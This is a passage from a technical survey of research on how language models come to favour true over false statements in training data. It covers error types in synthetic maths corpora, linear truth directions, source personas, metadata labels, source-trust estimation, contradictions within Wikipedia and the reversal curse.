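- A solution with a coherent error follows a false rule, $a(b+c)=ab+c$, and gets $2x+5$. The corpus applies this rule to every problem of the same type.

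Each version of the corpus contains only one kind of error. Krestnikov trained GPT-2-style models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on each version. A second corpus gives each problem only one solution, which is correct half the time.

### Why comparing pairs misleads

Testing whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one is the obvious check, but it doesn't measure how much probability the model puts on wrong answers in total. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong answers 0.05. The model scores 100% because the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one, yet the wrong answers together are as probable as the right one. Training favors this even split when half of the solutions in the corpus are wrong.

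Krestnikov's current version therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced. The *summed share* of the correct solution is

$$S = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_i p(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

In the example, the score is $0.5/(0.5 + 10\times 0.05)$, or 50%. A model that reproduces the corpus frequencies scores 50% regardless of how the errors are distributed, so a model that scores higher favours correct solutions beyond their frequency in the corpus. A lower score is ambiguous, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics also puts too much probability on wrong solutions.

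The table gives percentages. The first two columns of scores come from the corpus with two solutions per problem, and the last two from the corpus with one.

| Parameters | Pairs won, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, random errors (one solution) | Summed share, coherent errors (one solution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72 | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 84 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
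| 26 million | 89 | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 87 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

With random errors, the largest model favoured correct solutions by 9 points, whereas the pair comparison suggests 37. On the first corpus, the smaller models picked the correct solution in most pairs but showed no measurable preference for correct solutions. Their low shares of correct solutions probably reflect weak mathematical ability. In a related check, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions scored 64%, whereas a competent model would score 100%.

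When the errors were coherent, models of every size showed no preference for the truth, and their choices depended instead on how often each kind of solution appeared in training. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rules, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. Pairs are a fair test here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

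A perfect predictor would score 50% on both kinds of error, so the 59% comes from how a limited model falls short of the minimum loss. A model that fits the data better would not necessarily score as high.

### Errors that a model can predict

The first version of the paper claimed that the preference for correct solutions grows with the complexity of the false system. In one experiment, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, picked at random. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution rose from 47% to 88%. However, the summed share of correct solutions fell from 48% to 39%, so the extra rules had only split the wrong solutions' share among more alternatives. Krestnikov withdraws this claim and two others. One was that coherent errors push the preference below chance; the wrong solutions were slightly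 shorter, which distorted the scores. The other was that the preference for correct solutions exists at every model size.

The important factor seems to be whether a model can predict which error will appear. To test this, Krestnikov made false answers to multiplication problems by adding an offset to the correct product, and varied the method of choosing the offset between versions of the corpus. In the versions that used one, two or three digits, the offset came from a fixed table of ten. These are the summed shares of the correct answer on new problems for a model with 474 million parameters.

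| How the corpus chose the false answer | Summed share (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 |
| From a combination of all the numbers in the problem | 54.8 |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8 |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2 |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4 |
| By one false rule throughout | 49.9 |

The models never learned the pattern that used all the numbers, so those errors had the same effect as random ones. They partly learned the one-digit pattern, and the correct answer's share fell below 50%. The contrast persisted in a model with 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 56.6% against random errors, 49.3% against a single rule and 43.7% against the one-digit pattern.

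These models still gave the correct answer more probability than the false answer that the pattern picks out (65% of the probability shared by the two), so the low summed share doesn't show that they came to prefer the false system. The summed share is low because the models also gave probability to the other false answers, and they may have done so only because they were less sure of the correct one. The ratios can't show whether this was the reason, and Krestnikov kept only those and deleted the trained models.

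Another experiment gave a result that doesn't fit. A false rule with a single constant produced exactly one wrong solution per problem, so that solution should have been as easy for a model to predict as any other coherent error. Yet the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov doesn't establish which properties of a false rule determine whether a model still favors the correct solution.

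Consistency with other material may be one factor that favors correct answers. When Krestnikov added steps to the coherent-error problems that checked the result in a different way, correct solutions won 71% of pairs in the smallest model, compared with 47% without the checks. This test did not include the summed share. Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth that a false system can be as coherent as the true one. Such a system is easy to build in a corpus with only a few rules. A false claim about chemistry or geography has to fit with many more facts, so large corpora may expose some false systems that these small ones didn't, but nobody has shown that they do.

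The models are small and the subject is narrow. The preference against random errors appeared on both main corpora at 86 million parameters. On new problems, it rose clearly above 50% only in models with a newer design and at least 418 million parameters. A GPT-2-style model of nearly the same size scored an inconclusive 51.2%. The models with over a billion parameters were trained for less than half a pass through their corpus.

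The summed share does not work as a measure on natural text. Krestnikov swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs, and each gap had an average of 2,764 possible wrong names. Even a model trained on unaltered paragraphs put at most 5.6% of the summed probability on the right name. When each name always had the same replacement, true and altered paragraphs could be compared in pairs, and the true one was favoured 46% to 49% of the time. This agrees with the mathematics results for coherent errors.

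### A direction for truth

None of this requires a model to represent truth as such. Several teams have nevertheless found something inside larger models that looks like a representation of it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". As a model reads a statement, it computes a list of thousands of numbers at each token, called its *hidden state*. Marks and Tegmark averaged the hidden states for true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

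$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that labels a new statement according to how far its hidden state lies along a direction such as $\theta$. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes were trained only on comparisons between numbers, yet they correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have learned something more general than either topic.

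That something is more than how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model ranks "France" as the most probable country, although that completion makes the statement false. Across negated statements about cities, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63. Probes trained to separate probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on some test sets where truth and probability diverged.

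The direction also influences what a model writes. Marks and Tegmark prompted the models to label Spanish translations as true or false, and added $\theta$ to the hidden states of false ones. They scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, but a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. This test therefore separates truth from likelihood much less cleanly than the probes do. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, which may explain why the likelihood direction scored so high.

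Marks and Tegmark report that in 2023 two philosophers, B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, pointed out that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not" and might therefore detect a feature that only accompanied truth in the training examples. Probes that learn from consistency without labels had similar trouble. Training on statements together with their negations helped, and larger models did better. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so a probe for one would reverse true and false on the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement shared a direction.

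Their other objection still stands. Researchers can't use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed or being verifiable. Marks and Tegmark accept this as a limitation. To tell the properties apart, a researcher would need statements that most people get wrong, and would need to know that the model had some way of learning the truth about them.

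### Reliable and unreliable sources

Nobody labelled the training text as true or false, but Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that the direction comes from the sources of the text. Health agencies and serious newspapers tend to agree on facts and write in a formal style, while conspiracy sites have their own habits. A model that groups similar sources can predict each of them better. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a *persona*, and propose that a model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text as that persona would.

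They tested this on Alpaca, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using questions from TruthfulQA. A linear probe on Alpaca's hidden state at the end of a question could partly predict whether the answer it was about to write would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't determine personality should not help with a question about climate. The share of truthful answers nevertheless rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to the researchers' own ratings. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers reduced the share to 10% and 7%, respectively. Training on ordinary trivia questions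 brought no improvement.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning switched the model to a truthful persona it already had. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. This worry is more serious because, on another set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, although untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn to be generally untruthful than that a few hundred examples make it generally truthful.

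To control the sources completely, they trained tiny models on equations written by invented agents. Each arithmetic symbol had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one version of the corpus, agents A and B nearly always used the true meanings and agent C nearly always used the false ones. Agent G used the true meanings of three symbols and never used the fourth symbol. The model predicted that G would use the fourth symbol's true meaning. In a second version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two of the four symbols, with little overlap, so no group of agents was reliable for all four. The model then predicted that G would use the fourth symbol's false meaning.

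Probes could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation from the first model's hidden state, whichever agent was writing. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer is selected.

The random assignment of meanings also limits what the experiment can show about truth. The model learned which agents agree with one another. If the researchers had swapped the labels, A and B would have been the liars and C the honest agent, and the corpus would have been just as easy to learn.

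### True statements in true company

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation that does not require sources to have names, as the arithmetic agents did, or styles, as real sources do. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that detects one falsehood in a text can predict the rest of it better by giving further false statements a higher probability.

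Their evidence came from a dataset of events mentioned in articles, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) labelled in *MAVEN-FACT* according to whether the events happened. Of the 71,274 events labelled as certain, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread independently, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would both be certain-false. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high. Even taken at face value, this is a weak signal, since finding one certain-false event in an article raises the chance that another is certain-false only from about 2% to about 4%.

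A bigger problem with this evidence is that Li and colleagues had their annotators judge each event from the text alone. "Certain-false" therefore seems to mark events that the article says did not happen. In the sentence "The army did not attack the city", the attack would get that label even if the sentence is true. The figures show that denials cluster within articles, but not whether falsehoods do.

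The rest of the argument uses an artificial corpus in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are their attributes, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, the truth rate. Otherwise, both are random picks from a set of $n$ attributes.

Consider how well a model that has memorised the correct attributes can predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the remaining $1-\rho$ over the others. For large $n$, its average loss on that token is

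$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{n} = H(\rho) + (1-\rho)\ln n$$

where $H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$ is called the *binary entropy* of $\rho$. A model that knows whether the example is a true one has no loss on true examples and a loss of $\ln n$ on random ones, for an average of $(1-\rho)\ln n$. Knowing saves exactly $H(\rho)$. The saving is largest, at 0.69, when half of the examples are true, and is only 0.056 when 99% are. The first pair gives the answer away, because a wrong $y$ can only come from a random example.

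A model can use this clue only after it has memorised which attribute belongs to which subject, so learning happens in two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model with a single attention layer on 512 subjects with a truth rate of 99%. Within the first 1,000 batches, it had memorised the attributes and predicted the correct one with near certainty, even after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches, or a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false first pair, which lowered its loss.

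The researchers traced how a simplified version of the model does this. It retrieves the attribute it predicts for $x$ and compares it with the actual $y$, roughly by subtracting one vector from the other. If the two match, they cancel out, leaving a shorter hidden state than a mismatch would. Layer normalisation, a standard component, then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, which magnifies the prediction for $y'$ more when the state was short. The model's prediction is therefore more confident after a true pair than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation step, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones at the first attribute.

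Ravfogel and colleagues say that "true" in this corpus means the attribute that most often follows a subject. If most documents named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same mechanism would treat "Canberra" as a sign of unreliable text. The false attributes are also scattered at random, like the errors that Krestnikov's larger models partly resisted. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods are less evenly spread, and they didn't test a corpus with a consistent set of false attributes.

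They also looked for signs of the same behaviour in more realistic models. Small models trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false went through the same two phases. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had ordinary pretraining, the probability of the correct ending to a sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction like Marks and Tegmark's tended to raise the probability again. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would also give more wrong endings after wrong examples.

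### Which falsehoods survive training

Errors that differ from one another do the least damage. Suppose 100 documents give the year of a battle. Twenty are right, and the other 80 contain misprints, none of which appears more than twice. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right year a probability of 20% and no wrong year more than 2%. Sampling from these probabilities would produce a wrong answer four times out of five, but always choosing the most probable answer gives the right year every time. Krestnikov tested models this way, always taking the most probable next character. The largest model trained with random errors solved 53% of new problems, and the one trained with coherent errors solved 36%.

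If 25 of those 80 documents had copied the same misprint, the wrong year would come first. Popular misconceptions survive training for this reason, and so do doctrines such as astrology, whose claims fit together and recur in many texts. Outdated facts survive too, because documents written before a change all give the same old answer. When a false statement appears only once, about somebody the corpus never mentions again, nothing else in the corpus contradicts it, so a model can learn it as readily as a true one. Krestnikov points out that data filters that rely on errors being diverse would also miss coordinated errors. An editor with limited time would therefore do better to correct widely shared errors than scattered misprints.

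A model can learn a falsehood without repeating it in its answers. If Joshi and colleagues are right, a model can learn what both astronomers and astrologers write about the planets, and use the context to choose between them. Some falsehoods are therefore harmless as long as the context shows what kind of source the text comes from. Ordinary text often gives only faint clues, but developers can make the source explicit by labelling each document with it.

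## Source labels: telling a model which documents to trust

If documents were labelled by type, an editor would not have to delete many of the falsehoods in a corpus, and novels, horoscopes and old newspapers could all stay. In the Sydney example, marking atlases and holiday blogs differently would let a model predict each document's answer with certainty. But a user's question has no marker, so the same model might still answer "Sydney" 70% of the time. Labels would help more if they also changed what the model learns from each document, so that it used statements from good sources to answer unlabelled questions.

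### Labels in pretraining

In a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model stores when most of its corpus is useless. They counted knowledge in bits, with 16 bits for a birth date and about 48 for a whole biography, excluding the name. GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each person appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

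The researchers then diluted the corpus so that seven eighths of the text was junk and one eighth described the people they would test the model on. In most versions, the junk described people picked from a pool of 100 million, so large that the average member appeared less than once. The last column compares the model's storage of the useful facts with its storage at 100 appearances and no junk.

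| Junk | Marker on useful text | Appearances of each useful person | Useful facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | no | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| 100 million people | no | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 100 million people | no | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 100 million people | yes | 100 | about 1/2 |
| 100 million people | yes | 300 | the same |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | no | 100 | the same |

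Allen-Zhu and Li put a single special token at the start of each useful biography. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, but they didn't test domain names. The junk biographies were exactly as arbitrary as the useful ones and no more false. They differed only in that they hardly ever recurred. The experiment therefore shows that a marker can protect repeated facts from many one-off facts, but not whether it can protect true statements from false ones.

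Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested real domain names as labels on real web pages. Each document began with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and the training loss covered only the text after it. Since users don't put web addresses in front of their questions, the last 10% of training used pages without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. When training kept the labels until the end, the average was only 50.3%.

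These averages are a poor measure of factual knowledge. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, rose only from 36.1% to 36.3%, and three of the ten scores fell. TruthfulQA rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on the extra text raised it almost as much, to 37.8%. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment, though they argue that repeated runs would vary little.

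When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the labels evidently needed only to show which documents belonged together. The researchers suggest that the model may learn more from groups that prove useful, or may organise the text better without any measure of quality, but their experiments don't show which.

Labels can also affect a trained model's accuracy when they are added to the prompt. On a test of common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt, the labelled model scored 54.7% without a web address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This fits the idea that a model infers what kind of source it is continuing. Made-up addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" raised the labelled model's average across ten tests by half a point and barely affected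 the ordinary model's.

Training with source labels may make models worse at handling short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments with models trained on text from artificial grammars, whose hidden structure the researchers knew. Given a short prompt, models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure than models trained without them. With longer prompts, the two did about equally well. This could matter for factual questions, many of which are short.

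### A source with a track record

None of these labels had a history of being right or wrong. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave two labels such a history and tested whether it affected later learning. They gave each of 4,000 famous people from a database a random string as an alias. A *definition* linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source and "xyz" is the alias. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

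The tags were random too, so they had no meaning from pretraining. The answers always fitted the person named in a definition with the reliable tag, and never the person named in one with the unreliable tag. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom.

The experiment had two stages.

1. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions with both tags and on the matching questions and answers. The model could learn here which tag went with definitions that fitted the answers.
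2. They fine-tuned it further on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. Nothing in this stage indicated which definitions to rely on, except the tags.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases and counted the answers that fitted the definitions. The model gave more such answers for aliases with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model could predict both equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged ones when answering. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed it to.

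In this experiment, "reliable" means only that a text is useful for predicting other text. If the researchers had paired the definitions with invented answers that agreed with them, the tag would have been just as reliable. An astrology handbook is reliable in this sense for predicting horoscopes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as more credible if enough other text seems to support them.

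They also varied how often the tags were right. When the reliable tag was no better than the unreliable one, the tags made no difference. When the reliable tag matched the answers 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable source's wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's right ones, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted those wrong definitions. A good record can therefore make a source's occasional errors more influential.

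Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers had expected this, because the task depends on knowing facts such as where Socrates lived. A much smaller model, trained from scratch on puzzles about lists of numbers, showed the effect weakly, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary language.

The effect depended heavily on word order. The standard definitions gave the tag, then the alias, then the person. On direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the effect disappeared unless the person came last. This partly reflects the *reversal curse*, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". But moving only the tag to the end also removed the effect on direct questions, and weakened it on ordinary ones. A tag at the end can't help a model predict the statement before it.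 Encyclopaedias and scientific papers usually put the reference after the claim, which this evidence suggests is the wrong place for influencing what a model learns.

In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they trained on everything in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag. Still, the two-stage result is a warning against assuming that a tag with a good record helps more than one with no record, because the gap between the two familiar tags shows only that the model did better with one than with the other.

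The researchers consider two mechanisms, both of which could contribute to the effect. The first concerns the direction in which each training update moves the model's parameters. After the first stage, updates from new definitions with the reliable tag pointed in a direction more similar to updates from the matching questions, so learning such a definition would also improve the answers. Larger training batches, which should reduce this similarity, weakened the effect but also lowered all the other scores.

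The other proposal is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and has learned to retrieve mainly the reliable kind. The researchers tested this by training linear probes on the model's hidden states as it processed a question. With the standard word order, the probes could not predict which tag had accompanied the alias's definition. The model is therefore unlikely to use the tag when it answers, and the tag probably has its effect earlier, when the model learns the definition.

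### When nobody supplies a label

Most web text has no marker of quality, but its style may serve as one. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles, with five wordings of each. The researchers then checked which version of each fact the model gave the higher probability.

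The model favoured the newspaper version over the one written like a novel in 63.9% of cases, and over the social-media version in 60.7%. It showed no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5% of cases. These preferences were modest on average but varied a lot by type of fact. The model favoured newspapers over novels for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. It still favoured newspapers when the test sentences were themselves written like a novel, so the preference did not come from the wording of the test. A Pythia model of similar size favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time.

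Li and colleagues suspected that a model favours formal text because formal text usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and opened some biographies with "According to" and a newspaper's name. Other biographies, which named no source, agreed with one group more often than the other. The model learned to favour the group with more support, even on people for whom no other biographies supported either group's claims. When both groups had equal support, the model favoured neither. It also learned to favour some issues of a single newspaper over others, based on whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

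The same method also changed the preference for formal style, which disappeared when the other biographies supported newspapers and novels equally and reversed when they supported novels nine times out of ten. This is good evidence that agreement can shape such preferences during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues didn't run the experiment in pretraining, so it is less certain that the original preference arose this way. Whatever its origin, the preference gives a false claim in tidy newspaper prose an advantage over a true one in a badly spelled forum post.

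### Who assigns the labels

Labelling a document with its domain name takes no work or judgement, but the model then has to learn from the corpus which domains are reliable. A developer who wants to label the reliable documents directly needs a way to identify them. People can't rate every site on the web, but *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that researchers at Google developed to estimate reliability automatically.

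The method defines a source's accuracy, $A$, as the probability that a value the source gives for a fact is correct. A program could use known accuracies to work out which facts are probably true, or known facts to work out the accuracies. It has neither, so it starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

1. Give every source an accuracy of 0.8.
2. Estimate the facts from the sources. If each question has one right answer and $n$ wrong ones, a source multiplies the odds of the value it gives by

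$$w = \frac{nA}{1-A}$$

Multiply the weights of all the sources that give the same value. Use 1 for any value that no source gives. Divide each result by the total for all $n+1$ values to get probabilities.
3. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability of the values it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing significantly.

Suppose that an atlas, an almanac and a blog give the capitals of four countries, and that each question has ten possible wrong answers.

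| Country | Atlas | Almanac | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Canada | Ottawa | Ottawa | Toronto |
| Brazil | Brasília | Brasília | Brasília |
| Turkey | Ankara | no entry | Istanbul |

Every source starts with a weight of $10 \times 0.8/0.2 = 40$. For Australia, Canberra gets $40 \times 40 = 1{,}600$, Sydney gets 40, and the nine other cities get 1 each, so Canberra's probability is $1{,}600/1{,}649$, or 97%. For Turkey, Ankara and Istanbul get 40 each, so both have a probability of 45%. The blog's accuracy then drops to 0.37 because its answers for Australia and Canada were outvoted, which breaks the tie over Turkey in later rounds.

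| Round | Probability of Ankara | Accuracy of atlas | Accuracy of almanac | Accuracy of blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The program has found the right capital of Turkey using only the three sources. Now suppose somebody copies the blog onto a second site. In the first round, Canberra and Sydney tie at 50%, as do Ottawa and Toronto. But Istanbul beats Ankara by two sources to one, which makes the blogs look more accurate than the atlas and the almanac. Sydney's probability then rises to 80% in the second round and 99% in the third. Because of one copy, the program now accepts all three of the blog's errors and rates the atlas as the least accurate source.

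Multiplying the weights is the mistake, because it is valid only if the sources make their errors independently. Identical errors suggest copying, since two careful sources will often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake on their own. Dong and colleagues cite methods for detecting copies but say that applying them to billions of web pages was still an open problem. Sources that share a doctrine cause similar trouble even if they don't copy one another, because their errors also agree.

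The full system also has to account for the many mistakes made by programs that extract triples from web pages. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two falsely give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs of varying quality return each answer 12 times in total. The system estimates the quality of each program, gives less weight to the poor ones, and assigns the American answer a probability of 99.5%.

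Dong and colleagues applied the system to 2.8 billion triples and obtained scores for 5.6 million websites. They checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 stated too many trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. Knowledge-Based Trust measures something other than popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a score above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

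An outside reference can prevent some of the failures. When Dong and colleagues set the starting accuracies by comparing sources with Freebase, a public knowledge base, the average squared error of the system's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The test favored this method because the test itself treated the contents of Freebase as true. The method can still help, as the capitals example shows. If comparison with a reference work has already revealed other errors in the blogs, so that both blogs start at 0.4 while the atlas and almanac start at 0.8, the program chooses Canberra, Ottawa and Ankara despite the copying.

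## Deductive Closure Training: making a model agree with itself

A model can look for contradictions without a trusted reference, and even carefully edited text contains many of them. In *Deductive Closure Training*, a model writes out what follows from a statement and what contradicts it. A program then picks the set of statements most likely to be true together, and the model trains on that set. The method assumes that removing contradictions brings a model closer to the truth.

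### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They split its text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each give one piece of information, and counted a fact as inconsistent if anything else in the encyclopedia contradicts it. Their program, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search for conflicting passages, explain unfamiliar terms and tell apart people with the same name. It flags facts that may be inconsistent, and a person makes the final decision.

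Semnani and colleagues picked 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia made on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these as inconsistent, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, or between 38 million and 122 million facts across Wikipedia. The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, but 1.6% is a more cautious lower bound given the sampling error.

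Most of the contradictions are small. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article says he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions from important articles, 55% were about numbers, and 23% involved numbers that differed by one. Some contradictions appear only when a reader combines several articles. For example, one article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another says the sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

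Finding contradictions takes a lot of work. Even with CLAIRE's findings, the paid annotators spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. Given one inconsistent fact and one consistent one, the best fully automatic system ranked the inconsistent one as more suspicious only 75% of the time. Programs raised false alarms about rounded numbers, people who share a name, and statements about different dates. They also sometimes treated "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as a contradiction.

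These errors also affect the tests that researchers build from Wikipedia. Other Wikipedia passages contradict 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, labels as supported by Wikipedia.

### The reversal curse

Models contradict themselves, and they also often miss the most immediate consequences of what they have learned. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which complicated the experiments with source tags. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 wordings of each. For some facts, every wording put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could produce the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts always worded with the name first, it scored 50.0% in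 the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it showed no sign of partial learning.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on questions about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data.

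If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", then the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Not every sentence with "is" can be reversed, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Socrates is a philosopher" does not imply that every philosopher is Socrates. A model can easily make the Hawthorne inference when the first statement is in its prompt, so it is capable of the logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training objective is responsible for the reversal curse. When the model trains on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of...", the loss rewards predicting the composition from the name, but not the name from the composition. A knowledge base avoids the problem because the same triple can answer questions in both directions.

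The reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare, according to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024). In the same study, training models on reversed text while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders largely removes the failures, and attributes them to word order rather than to any misunderstanding of inverse relations.

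*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looks at what changes inside a model when training does overcome the reversal curse. After ordinary next-token training, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 still scored near 0% on reversed facts. Training it to restore masked words raised its score to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When the researchers never masked the name that the reversed question asks for, the score returned to 0%. The model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. Both results suggest that the model had learned the reverse as a separate fact and had not deduced it.

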